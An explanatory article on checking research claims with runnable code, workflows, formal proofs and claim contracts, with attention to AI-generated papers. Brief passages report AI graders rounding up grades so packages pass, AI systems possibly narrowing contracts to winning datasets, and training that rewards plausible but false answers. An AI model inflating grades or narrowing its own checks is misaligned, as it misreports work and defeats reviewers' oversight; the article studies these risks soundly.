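# Executable science: code, workflows and formal proofs as checks on AI-generated research claims

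## What it means to check a claim by running something

Executable checking means publishing a research claim with something a computer can run to test part of it. Researchers who report an average can attach the script that computes it. For an analysis with many stages, they can attach a workflow, a written sequence of steps that software carries out in order, from the raw data to the final figure. A mathematician can translate a theorem and its proof into the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Researchers developed these practices to check their own work and each other's, and now also use them to check research produced by artificial intelligence (AI).

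An AI research system is a large language model (a program trained on text that can write both text and code) connected to tools. It carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next step. It may search the literature, write and run a program, revise the program based on the output, and then draft a manuscript. The result is usually a scientific paper with figures and tables, the code behind them and, in mathematics, sometimes a formal proof. Only the code and the formal proof can be run, and most of what the paper asserts is in its prose.

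### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three objects that every such check involves. The *claim* is what the author asserts in words, formulas, tables or figures. The *executable artefact* is what the computer runs or checks to support the claim, such as a script, workflow, test or formal proof. The *verdict* is the result of the check, such as "proof accepted", "test failed", or a number that matches the printed one.

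A check can fail because the software reports a wrong result for the artefact it ran, or because the artefact doesn't match what the author claimed. A sound tool prevents the first kind of failure but not the second, because the claim is not part of its input.

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "the 1,000 patients took 12.4 days on average to recover". The accompanying script reads 1,000 rows, discards every row whose dates it cannot convert, and prints the average recovery time for the rest, which is 12.4 days. One hospital wrote its dates in a different format, so the script discards the rows for its 100 patients, who took 25 days on average. Including them would raise the overall average to (900 × 12.4 + 100 × 25) / 1,000, or 13.66 days.

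The verdict here is correct about the artefact. The mean of those 900 numbers is 12.4 on any computer. A fault between artefact and verdict would be different, for example a bug in the averaging routine that produced the wrong mean. Such bugs are rare in established statistical software, which its developers test against known answers. But the routine receives only the 900 numbers, with no information about how many patients the paper describes, so even a correct routine cannot detect that a hospital is missing.

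The same script and output would have supported the paper if the text had said that patients with unreadable dates were excluded and 900 remained. The mismatch is between the text and the code, so somebody has to compare the two to find it. Printing the number of rows would help, provided that a reader then compares 900 with the 1,000 in the text. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* when it establishes exactly the claim made, with the same objects, conditions and conclusion. The patient script does not meet that standard, although it runs without error.

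The same division holds for much more elaborate software. Eigner and colleagues set out, for five classes of tool, what a favourable verdict establishes and what it leaves open:

| Kind of tool | What the verdict establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Lean) | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's claim |
| Symbolic algebra (Wolfram Language) | An identity holds under stated assumptions | Whether a check of particular instances holds in general |
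| Numerical computation (MATLAB) | A number is right within a stated tolerance | Cases close to the tolerance, and errors in setting up the problem |
| Statistics (R) | An estimate or test result is right for the data and model supplied | Whether those are the data and model that the paper describes |
| Physical simulation (COMSOL) | The equations, cut into small cells, have this solution | Whether the equations, parameters and cells are those that the paper describes |

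Repeating a calculation with a second tool does not necessarily reveal a mistake. If another analyst recomputes the patients' average in a different programming language, but starts from the 900 rows that the script kept, the two programs will give the same result. That match is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, but no evidence that those rows are the right sample.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

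Re-running the patient script is a *reproduction*. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. *Replication* means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. The committee that wrote the report chose these definitions because disciplines had used the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways, so older papers may use them differently. It expected reproductions to agree almost to the last digit in many cases, and replications to agree to varying degrees. It also warned that a failed replication does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because an unknown source of variation may have affected the new study.

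*Robustness* is a separate property. A result is robust if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as those using a different treatment of outliers, statistical model or definition of "recovered". An analyst who made these choices afresh, starting from the file of 1,000 patients, might well notice the missing hospital. A replication with new patients might also produce a longer average, but the difference could have many causes besides a date format.

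Three projects have measured these properties in the social and behavioural sciences, all on papers from 2009 to 2018. Gay, Miske and colleagues tested reproduction in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, using a sample of 600 papers. Data were available for only 144 of them, and the team could rebuild the dataset for 38 more. Of the 143 papers it assessed, the team rated 53.6% as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately reproducible. Missing data therefore prevented far more reproductions than results that did not match.

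*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers attempts to repeat 274 positive findings with new evidence. The replication teams found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 findings (55.1%), although most of the new studies were large enough to nearly always detect an effect of the original size.

A result that can be reproduced by its published procedure may still change when other analysts choose their own methods. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts, who chose how to test it. The team had first tried to reproduce each original result by the published procedure and left out the studies where this failed. Even so, only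 34% of the new effect sizes fell within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, a scale that expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and 57% fell within 0.20. The conclusions held up better. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% pointed the opposite way. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. Five analysts cannot try every reasonable method, and these had seen the original paper, which may have led some to follow its method and others to depart from it.

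An executable artefact is built for reproduction and makes it easy. It also makes robustness easier to test, because another researcher can change a line and run the code again. For replication, it provides at most the instructions, and someone still has to collect new data.

### From figure buttons to formal proofs

The case for publishing the whole computation came out of exploration seismology, where researchers process recorded vibrations into images of the rock below ground. Schwab and colleagues recall that in the mid-1980s, researchers at Jon Claerbout's laboratory at Stanford usually could not redo their own computations "without considerable agony" a few months after finishing a project. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) describes how the laboratory addressed this by publishing its reports on CD-ROM, with buttons in the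 figure captions that recalculated the figures from their data, parameters and programs.

They also devised a test in which one command deletes ("burns") every figure labelled "reproducible", a search confirms that none is left on the disk, another command rebuilds them all, and a person checks whether the original illustrations have come back. They wrote that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert: "a clerk can do it". The test requires no opinion about geology, so a rebuilt figure is evidence that the image follows from the files on the disk, but not that the rock looks like that. In one of the laboratory's progress reports, with 18 authors and 246 illustrations, only somewhat more than half of the illustrations were reproducible. The others were mostly line drawings, along with some images made at other sites or on the laboratory's parallel computer.

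Two Stanford statisticians, Buckheit and Donoho, brought Claerbout's argument to a wider public. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), they summarized it by writing that an article about computational science is "not the scholarship itself, it is merely advertising of the scholarship". To them, the scholarship was the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. They released their own software and instructions, a library of more than 700 files for signal analysis, so that readers could regenerate every figure in their group's published articles on the subject.

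Buckheit and Donoho's evidence was anecdotal and included their own lapses. After an 18-hour day adjusting some thirty figures, they could not easily tell which of a few hundred printed sheets matched the settings described in their article. In another story, a composite of two real incidents, an author admits that he left the parameters out of his paper because he had forgotten which ones gave the attractive picture. In a third, a student keeps telling a professor that an idea "doesn't work". The problem may be the idea, the program, the parameters or the plotting, and the professor cannot find out which without entering the student's computing environment. Claerbout had said that working this way took little effort beyond systematic filing. Buckheit and Donoho strongly disagreed, but thought the effort worthwhile, partly because it guards against sloppiness and self-delusion.

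Computational notebooks have since made the arrangement common. A Jupyter notebook, for instance, combines explanatory text, code and its output in a single document, and a reader can change a line of code and run it again.

Buckheit and Donoho compared a figure without its software to a theorem without its proof. Mathematics was their model of a well-run field because others could confirm a result by reading its proof. Three years later, in 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that referees could not fully confirm this way. Johannes Kepler had conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculation. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recounts that twelve referees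 worked on the proof for years before giving up, exhausted. It was published in full nearly eight years after submission, without the referees' complete certification.

Hales responded by having a proof assistant check the whole proof, including both the written argument and the computer calculations. A proof assistant relies on a kernel, a small program that checks each inference. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished the work in 2014, after about 20 years of combined labour and half a million lines of proof script. One part, a collection of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time to verify.

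Even this careful project leaves a gap between claim and artefact, because Kepler's claim is about density and the word "density" does not appear in the formal theorem. The theorem treats a packing as a set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of balls of radius 1. It states that for every packing there is a number c such that a sphere of any radius r ≥ 1 around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the points. To get from there to Kepler's claim, a reader divides by r³. The number of balls divided by r³ is the share of the sphere that they fill, apart from effects at the boundary. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18, or about 0.74, as the sphere grows. This argument is short and convincing, but the reader has to supply it because it is not part of the formal theorem.

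The proof had also changed. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they formalised a rewritten version that divides up space differently, and corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. They therefore decline to say that the original proof is free of error. Their work is very strong evidence that Kepler's conjecture is true, but weaker evidence that the original proof, which the referees struggled with, is correct.

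### What changes when a machine writes the paper

When people wrote all the papers, a careful write-up was weak evidence of careful work, since both took the same person's time. A language model weakens that link because it can write a fluent methods section whether or not the analysis behind it is any good. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting bottleneck, in which generative models produce hypotheses quickly but verification still depends on slow, manual evaluation by experts. They add that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, rewards answers that look right to the raters, even if they are false.

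Artefacts have also come to take less work to produce. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. The proof already existed in ordinary mathematical prose, and the 11-day figure is the company's own. Compared with the 20 years of work on Kepler's conjecture, it still suggests that formalising a proof need no longer be the most laborious part of checking it.

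Comparing the artefact with the claim has not become easier to the same degree, because it takes a reader who understands what the author meant. As AI output grows, more of these readers are needed. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that same month, with Lean versions of about 42% of the main results. For those results, Lean can check each inference, but a mathematician must still check whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the manuscript.

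## Turning a written claim into parts a machine can test

Unlike mathematical theorems, empirical claims usually don't come with all their conditions, so anyone who wants to test one by computer must first work out what the test should be. For example, machine-learning papers often make claims like "our method improves accuracy by 0.6 points over the baseline". Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that a system labels correctly, and the baseline is the system used for comparison.

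### What the sentence leaves out

To write the test, a programmer has to settle at least seven things, and the sentence gives little help with most of them.

| Part of the claim | What the sentence gives | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nothing | The dataset and its version |
| Split | Nothing | Which examples train the system and which ones test it |
| Metric | "Accuracy", in points | Whether every example counts equally, or every class |
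| Baseline | That there is one | Which system, with which settings, and whether the authors re-ran it or copied its published score |
| Number of runs | Nothing | How many runs, with which seeds, and how to combine them |
| Comparison rule | A gain of 0.6 | How far from 0.6 the result may lie and still count |
| Scope | Nothing | The datasets and conditions under which the gain should appear |

The definition of accuracy can reverse a result. Suppose a test set has 900 photographs of healthy leaves and 100 of diseased ones. A new method labels 810 of the healthy leaves and 40 of the diseased leaves correctly, and the baseline labels 801 and 43 correctly. If accuracy means the share of all photographs labeled correctly, the new method scores 85.0% and the baseline 84.4%. If it means the average of the scores for the two classes, the new method scores 65% and the baseline 66%. A script has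 to use one formula or the other, so its author must choose, and readers can see the choice.

The number of runs matters because the gain usually varies with the seed, and authors who report only their best run tend to overstate it.

Papers often omit details of this kind. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 23 machine-learning papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the text fully specified only 45.4%. They also sorted 3,050 of the requirements, from five papers, by kind. The two largest groups concerned which system to run on which dataset and how many times (24.1%), and how to score the results (18.5%). Public code can fill some of the gaps, but only 15 of the 23 papers had any.

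### Research packages for AI readers

Liu and colleagues propose publishing research as an *agent-native research artefact*, a package of linked text files and code that an AI system can search and run. The paper would become one of several documents that software generates from the package. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) favours the less drastic option of publishing the package alongside a report written for people.

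The package has four main folders. The "logic" folder holds the claims, definitions and experiment plans. The "src" folder holds the code, its settings and a list of the software, hardware and seeds. The "evidence" folder holds the result tables and logs, and "trace" records the project's history as a tree of questions, decisions, experiments and dead ends. Because the results are in a separate folder, a reviewer can withhold them from an AI system that re-runs the code, so that the system cannot copy the expected numbers.

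Each claim has an entry in the logic folder. For the running example, the *statement* field would contain the sentence about 0.6 points, and the *conditions* field would name the dataset, the split and the baseline. The *falsification criteria* field describes a result that would count against the claim, such as the method's average accuracy over five runs being no higher than the baseline's. The *status* field records whether the claim currently stands. The *proof* field links to the supporting experiments, another briefly describes their evidence, and *dependencies* lists related claims.

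To test the format, Liu and colleagues gave one AI agent the package and another the conventional material, usually the paper and any public code. On 450 questions about 30 research projects, the agents answered 93.7% correctly with the package and 72.4% with the conventional material. In 150 reproduction tasks from 15 papers, the success rates, weighted by difficulty, were 64.4% and 57.4%. This comparison favours the package because Liu and colleagues built it partly from the experts' lists of requirements, which the other agent did not receive. The 230 questions that an agent could answer from the papers themselves are a fairer test. On these, the scores were 96.7% and 89.8%, so the structure seems to help, but by less than the difference across all 450 questions would suggest.

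Agents that could read about earlier failures in the history folder made useful progress sooner on all five open-ended programming tasks, but finished ahead of agents without the folder on only three. On the other two, they kept to the recorded ideas while the agents without the folder found better ones.

The fields of a claim entry are still prose. A simple program can confirm that the falsification criteria are present, but somebody has to judge whether they make sense and whether the evidence meets them. Liu and colleagues gave part of this work to a language model and tested it by planting five errors in each of 23 packages. The model found 95 of the 115 errors, including every claim the researchers had broadened beyond its evidence. But it rounded up its overall grade for 17 packages just enough to pass them. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model should list the problems and a fixed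 rule should calculate the verdict.

### Contracts that fix the test

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a program that adds a *contract* to the entry for an individual claim. The contract contains the oracle, a fixed rule that decides whether a given result supports the claim. The method comes from software testing, where a programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original list", and a second program supplies inputs to test it. Liu is also the first author of the agent-native proposal.

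A contract has three parts: a condition P that selects the cases the claim covers, a map O that selects the quantities to read in each case, and a relation Q that those quantities must satisfy. If R(x) is the evidence for a case x, the test passes if Q(x, O(R(x))) is true for every x that meets P. In the running example, a case might be one named dataset together with five training runs of each system. O would pick out the two average accuracies, and Q would require their difference to round to 0.6. The runs form one case because the claim is about an average, which a single unlucky run does not contradict.

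Each case can pass, fail or remain undecided. A claim about every case gets the verdict "violated" if any case fails, "holds" if all pass, and "inconclusive" if none fails but some remain undecided. A claim about "at least four of five datasets" is violated only if at least two fail. ARATest saves the values that decided each violation, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

Rounding alone can make the check of the 0.6-point claim inconclusive. If a table gives the two averages as 85.0 and 84.4, each may be off by up to 0.05, so the difference before rounding lies between 0.5 and 0.7, but a gain stated as 0.6 must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The weaker claim that the method is more accurate than the baseline still holds, because rounding could not reverse the order. This check accounts only for rounding and does not test whether the gain is statistically significant.

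ARATest has a fixed catalogue of contract types, which He and colleagues call property skeletons. The first six in the table use numbers the authors have already reported. The next five need new runs of the code, and the last compares the outputs of two programs on sample inputs.

| Contract type | A claim of this type | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | The method beats the baseline on datasets A, B and C | A higher score on each named dataset |
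| Consistency | It wins on at least four of five datasets | The stated number of wins |
| Compound consistency | It improves on new data without getting worse on the old | Each group of results meets its own requirement |
| Best baseline | It beats every earlier method | A win against every baseline on a declared list |
| Numeric constraint | It gains 0.6 points | A calculated value within the stated bound or rounding range |
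| Reported count | No run fell below the baseline | An exact count over the complete set |
| Monotonic | Accuracy rises with more training data | Results that move in the stated direction |
| Invariant | The order of the photographs does not matter | The same result, within a tolerance, after the change |
| Threshold | Accuracy never falls below 80% | Every result on the safe side of the limit |
| Differential | Removing one component costs at least 0.5 points | An average difference of at least the stated size |
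| Equivalence | A cheaper component works as well | A difference that lies within a declared margin |
| Reference agreement | A faster program gives the same output | Matching outputs on the sampled inputs |

Two new fields link the contract to its source claim. *Kind* names the contract type, and *Domain* specifies the quantities, cases and tolerances. The original statement stays in the entry so that a reader can compare it with the contract. A language model may propose the two fields, but fixed code reads the numbers and calculates the verdict. If a contract refers to a table cell that the code cannot identify, ARATest returns no verdict.

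He and colleagues illustrate the binding with a paper on how well image classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures. The paper claims that one measure, LCA distance, predicts performance better than ordinary accuracy does on four named datasets. The contract lists those four, and on each of them LCA distance has the higher correlation with performance (0.903 against 0.275 on the first). On a fifth dataset, accuracy has the higher correlation (0.980 against 0.582). A test that used the whole table would reject the claim. ARATest reports that the claim holds and notes the fifth dataset as a documented boundary, because the paper limits the claim to the other four. If the paper had claimed the advantage for all datasets, the same numbers would have counted as an over-claim.

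### How much of a paper the contracts reach

He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims in 33 existing packages, mostly from machine-learning papers. An AI agent wrote the contracts and a separate AI reviewer compared them with the claims. Only 54 claims (22.2%) received a contract that the reviewer accepted as faithful and that ARATest could connect fully to evidence. ARATest's verdict was "held" for 32 of these, "inconclusive" for 14 and "violated" for eight. Half of the inconclusive verdicts had the rounding problem described above. The 22.2% share may be lower on new papers, because He and colleagues designed the catalogue while looking at these claims.

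Two of the eight violations exposed numerical errors in published papers, which the papers' authors have confirmed. In one, the text gives a training speed-up of 8.4 times, but the times in the paper's table give 8.66. Readers could easily miss this, since finding it means dividing one table entry by another. Two others came from smaller mismatches in the sources. The remaining four came from errors that the software introduced when it converted the papers into packages, such as swapping two column headings or turning a cautious claim into a strict one.

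In a second experiment, He and colleagues planted 553 faults in result tables from two papers. ARATest found all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. A language model with the same information found 342, and one with a calculator found 319. This gap overstates the models' weakness, because in 127 of its 211 misses, the model without a calculator correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different failed comparison. It gave the right verdict on 458 of the 504 sets of evidence. ARATest received each claim already translated into exact comparisons and only had to do the arithmetic, which makes its perfect score less surprising.

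The same contracts can test new results. An AI agent ran six tests on the released code of two papers; four passed and two were inconclusive. In one of the inconclusive tests, the agent replaced a setting in the code with the value stated in the paper, which lowered the measured rate by about 0.04. Readers could not have found this discrepancy from the reported tables alone. Running such tests without close supervision proved harder. In a later trial on three packages, only seven of 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports.

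### Argument graphs and the cost of checking

A contract tests one claim, but a paper's conclusion usually rests on several claims and on assumptions that connect them. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, 2026) proposes recording these connections in a *blueprint*, a graph that accompanies the paper. It is modelled on Lean's planning tool of the same name, which mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small statements that different people can formalise separately.

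In a blueprint for the running example, one node would hold the 0.6-point claim. Arrows labelled "supports" would lead to it from the result table, as evidence, and from an assumption, for instance that no test photograph is also in the training data. Other nodes hold definitions and open questions. A reviewer who suspects that the authors chose poor settings for the baseline can attach a "risk" node to the claim, and the authors can answer with a new node linked to that risk. About a dozen automatic rules give warnings, for example when an author marks a claim as supported but no arrow leads to it. A blueprint has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which decides whether a proof is complete, so "supported" means only that the author considers the claim settled.

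The case for doing this extra work is an argument about costs:

1. Peer review, citations and the reputation of journals filtered out bad work partly because even a plausible paper took time and expertise to write.
2. AI has made plausible papers much cheaper to write, but has not made checking them cheaper to a comparable degree.
3. Better AI will not restore the balance by itself, because careless or dishonest authors can still exploit the filters and every paper needs its own check.
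4. Checking validity, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims, often takes more work than judging novelty or importance. It also depends most on how the authors present their argument.
5. Prose makes validity hard to check, because the authors turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into a single line of text, and every reader has to reconstruct the network.
6. If the authors record the network once, each later reader can check a small part of it without reconstructing the rest.

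Ma concludes that authors should accept more work when writing. The proposal does not give the numbers needed to tell whether this would save time overall. If a blueprint takes the author 12 extra hours and saves each careful reader half an hour, it takes 24 such readers to make up for the author's time, far more than the usual number of reviewers. AI reviewers might add many readers, and AI assistance might reduce the author's 12 hours.

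The second premise may also weaken with time. Ma supports it with benchmarks on which AI systems were poor at finding errors in papers, but one of the main benchmarks dates from 2025 and may understate what current systems can do. The fifth premise fits human authors better than AI systems, which, as Ma acknowledges, may produce the prose without any underlying network of reasons. Asking an AI system for a blueprint might reveal the gaps, or the system might produce a plausible graph that hides them.

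Ma's prototype shows that the format is workable. People can edit a blueprint as a diagram in a web browser while AI agents edit the same file through typed commands, and changes pass between them in about a fifth of a second. Ma has not measured how long a blueprint takes to write, whether it saves reviewers time, or whether it helps them find more errors. Ma describes the benefit as an untested hypothesis.

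### Claims without an oracle

Some statements cannot be turned into a rule that a computer could apply. A script cannot test whether a gain of 0.6 points matters to farmers, or whether it means that the system "understands" leaf disease. When He and colleagues sorted 136 claims by contract type, 31 did not fit any type, including theorems and explanations of how a method works. In their main study, they could not fully connect 189 claims to evidence. They judged that 123 of these needed a different method of verification and that 49 had an unclear meaning.

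The proponents mostly accept this limit. Liu and colleagues leave significance and novelty to human reviewers. They expect reviewers would have more time for both once software handled missing files and mismatched tables. Ma restricts the cost argument to validity. Ma also provides a free-text node for cases where several reasons support a claim only when taken together, but warns that authors could use it to hide a weak argument.

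He and colleagues point out that a test can refute part of a claim about mechanism even when it cannot confirm the claim. Suppose researchers say that their method is more accurate because it ignores the background of each photograph. Replacing the backgrounds should then hardly change its answers. A large change would count against the explanation, while a small one would be consistent with it but would not show that ignoring the background causes the gain in accuracy.

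A more serious objection is that the oracle can narrow the claim. "Improves accuracy" may become "has a higher average on this test set", and a reader who sees the verdict "holds" may apply it to the broader claim. This narrowing occurred in He and colleagues' own study. When they restricted the agent to a smaller catalogue without numeric contracts, it wrote only 24, and the reviewer withdrew five for changing the claim, for instance by replacing a stated ratio with "greater than".

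An author could also narrow a claim deliberately. In the proposal by He and colleagues, the AI system writes the contract when it states the claim. It already has the result tables by then, so it could list only the datasets on which the method won. They respond that the entry keeps the original statement, the scope and the links to the evidence together, so a reviewer can look for such omissions, but they concede that the reviewer may not notice them.

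## Recording code, data and steps so that a result can be run again

Many of the contracts described above, and all reproductions, require running the code again. But research code that worked on its author's computer often stops with an error on someone else's, because it relied on things the author never recorded.

### Why released code fails

Suppose the script that averages the patients' recovery times loads a library (a package of ready-made functions) and opens the file "C:/Users/Maria/study/patients.csv". Another computer may not have the library, or may have a newer version in which a function the script uses has a different name. It will almost certainly not have Maria's folder. Notebooks can also give different results because authors can run the cells, which are separate blocks of code, in any order and as often as they like. If the first cell sets a counter to 0 and the second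 adds 1, an author who runs the second cell twice will see 2, while a reader who runs the notebook once from top to bottom will see 1.

Three large studies measured how often released code fails. They cover code published up to early 2023, so people rather than AI wrote nearly all of it. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) collected Python notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub and ran the cells in the order of their saved execution numbers. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tried three versions of the statistical language R on files that researchers had deposited at Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) followed GitHub links in biomedical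 articles and tried to run the Python notebooks that came with a list of required libraries.

| Code | Files tried | Ran without error | Gave the saved output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub notebooks, 2013–2018 | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| R files at Harvard Dataverse, 2010–2020 | 3,830 | 25% | Not measured |
| Notebooks from biomedical articles, to 2023 | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The R figure leaves out another 3,829 files that reached a time limit, usually one hour, before they either finished or failed.

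Missing libraries were the most common cause of failure in both notebook studies. They stopped 29% of the GitHub notebooks and 42% of the biomedical ones, while missing or unreachable files stopped 13% and 8%. A list of libraries was often no help. When Pimentel and colleagues tried to install the listed libraries for 118,483 notebooks, the installation failed for 63% of them. Many of the R failures had simple causes. After a program had replaced fixed folder addresses and added commands to install missing libraries, 40% of the R files ran. (That implies a failure rate of 60%, although the paper's abstract gives 56%.)

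The 4.0% in the table partly reflects the order in which the cells ran. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain, Brown and colleagues, 2025) notes that Pimentel's team later raised the share of matching notebooks from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying other orders.

AI coding agents also leave libraries off their lists of what the code needs. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, had three agents write 300 projects and ran each on a clean system with only the libraries the agent had listed. Overall, 68.3% of the projects ran, with rates of 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java. These rates are higher than those for the older human code, but the projects were new, so their libraries had not had years to change.

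*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, October 2026) compared the libraries that an agent declares, those it installs while working and those the program actually needs. It still found incomplete, redundant and inconsistent lists of libraries across three agents, four languages and fifty tasks. Ordinary tests of whether the program works did not detect these errors. For example, if an agent installs a library partway through a session but doesn't list it, every test on that machine will still pass.

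### Fixing the software environment

The simplest remedy is to *pin* each library by recording its exact version. Listing only "pandas", a common data library, will install whichever version is current on the day of the re-run, while listing "pandas 1.5.3" will install the same version each time, as long as it remains available. Libraries depend on other libraries, so a *lock file* records exact versions for those too. Samuel and Mietchen suspected that such indirect dependencies explained why installation failed for 5,429 of their notebooks. Pimentel and colleagues advise authors to pin every version and then test the list on a clean system, where a forgotten library will cause an error.

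A *container* packs the code together with its libraries, the programming language and the system files they need, and runs them separately from the other software on the computer. A short text file gives the instructions for building it. If those instructions don't specify exact software versions, a container built from them five years later may differ from the original, so it is safer to archive the built container too.

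Containers work less well when somebody has to reconstruct the environment afterwards. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, automatically built containers for 116 of the earlier biomedical projects, with 443 notebooks. This fixed 64 of the 96 earlier failures to install libraries, but only 59 notebooks ran without error, and only 15 reproduced every output. (The paper also gives a 71.5% success rate for notebooks without a list of libraries, which is inconsistent with a total of 59.) Where a project had no list, the program inferred the library names from the code but could not tell which versions had been used originally. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) reports a similar test on another research archive, where 119 of 460 R scripts ran without error in containers.

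Giving readers a working environment from the start probably helps more. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports success rates for computational social science methods of 90% with a preset environment and 72.2% with uncurated project folders, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A container cannot supply material that the authors never released. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), 15 of 19 notebooks were not reproducible, and 11 of those lacked data files. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) lists other obstacles that an AI agent met in published social-science materials. Some archives contained saved results but no script to produce them. Some scripts needed commercial software, or features that work only when a person has the program open on screen.

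### Recording the order of the steps

An analysis with several scripts also needs a record of their order. Trisovic and colleagues could not tell the order from the file names, so they may have run some scripts in the wrong order. They recommend a workflow format such as the Common Workflow Language, but found no R workflow library in any of the 2,109 replication packages they examined.

A *workflow engine* runs the steps in the right order and keeps track of which results are out of date. In Snakemake, the researcher writes a rule for each step, naming its input and output files. The engine then works backwards from the requested result to find the steps it needs. In Nextflow, steps pass their outputs to one another through channels, and a step can start as soon as its inputs arrive. A workflow written in the Common Workflow Language, a shared format, can run on several engines.

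The patient study could have a five-step workflow. The table shows which outputs the engine must recompute after a change to either the date formats that step 1 accepts or the random seed in step 3.

| Step | Reads | New date formats | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean the records | Patient file | Recompute | Keep |
| 2. Calculate the average | Output of step 1 | Recompute | Keep |
| 3. Estimate its margin of error by random resampling | Output of step 1 | Recompute | Recompute |
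| 4. Describe the hospitals | Hospital list | Keep | Keep |
| 5. Write the results page | Outputs of steps 2, 3 and 4 | Recompute | Recompute |

If the researchers add the missing hospital's date format, the output of step 1 gains 100 rows and the average in step 2 changes. Steps 3 and 5 depend on those outputs and must be rerun, but step 4's old output remains valid because it doesn't depend on them. A new seed changes only the margin of error and the page that reports it.

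To decide whether a file has changed, an engine can look at when somebody last saved it or compare its *content hash*. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a file with even one different character will in practice give a different one. The engine can combine these hashes into a key for each step:

k = H(code, settings, environment, h₁, …, hₙ)

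Here H is the hash function and h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the step's inputs. If the engine has already stored an output under the same key, it can reuse that output. This can also save work after a change. If no patient record used the new date format, step 1 would run again but produce an identical file. The keys of steps 2 and 3 would stay the same, so the engine could skip everything after step 1.

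All this depends on a complete list of inputs. If step 5 also reads an undeclared file of hospital closures, correcting that file doesn't change any key, so the engine keeps the outdated results page.

### Describing where a result came from

Provenance is a record of what actually happened when the steps in a workflow were run. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes provenance in terms of *entities*, such as files; *activities*, such as the run of a script; and *agents*, the people or programs responsible. For the patient study, a PROV record could state that the activity "calculate the average" used the cleaned table, generated the value 12.4 and was the responsibility of a named researcher. Anyone who doubted the 12.4 could follow the links back to the cleaned table and the original file.

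RO-Crate is a format for packaging such material. It adds a file of structured descriptions to a folder of data, code and results, and an extension called Workflow Run RO-Crate describes individual runs. PROV and RO-Crate can describe work by people or by software, but AI research systems produce several kinds of material that older records rarely had to include:

- **Prompts.** An instruction may have told the system which result to look for.
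- **Model versions and settings.** A provider can change the model behind a product name, and the same prompt may then give a different answer.
- **Tool calls.** These are the commands that the system ran and the responses it received, including any libraries it installed along the way.
- **Abandoned runs.** If a system tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The script for the one successful analysis will run perfectly and show no sign of the other 19.

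PROV-AGENT, proposed by Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues in 2025, adds an AI agent's interactions to the provenance record of the whole workflow. A reader can then trace a figure back to the script that produced it, and from there to the prompt that led the model to write the script.

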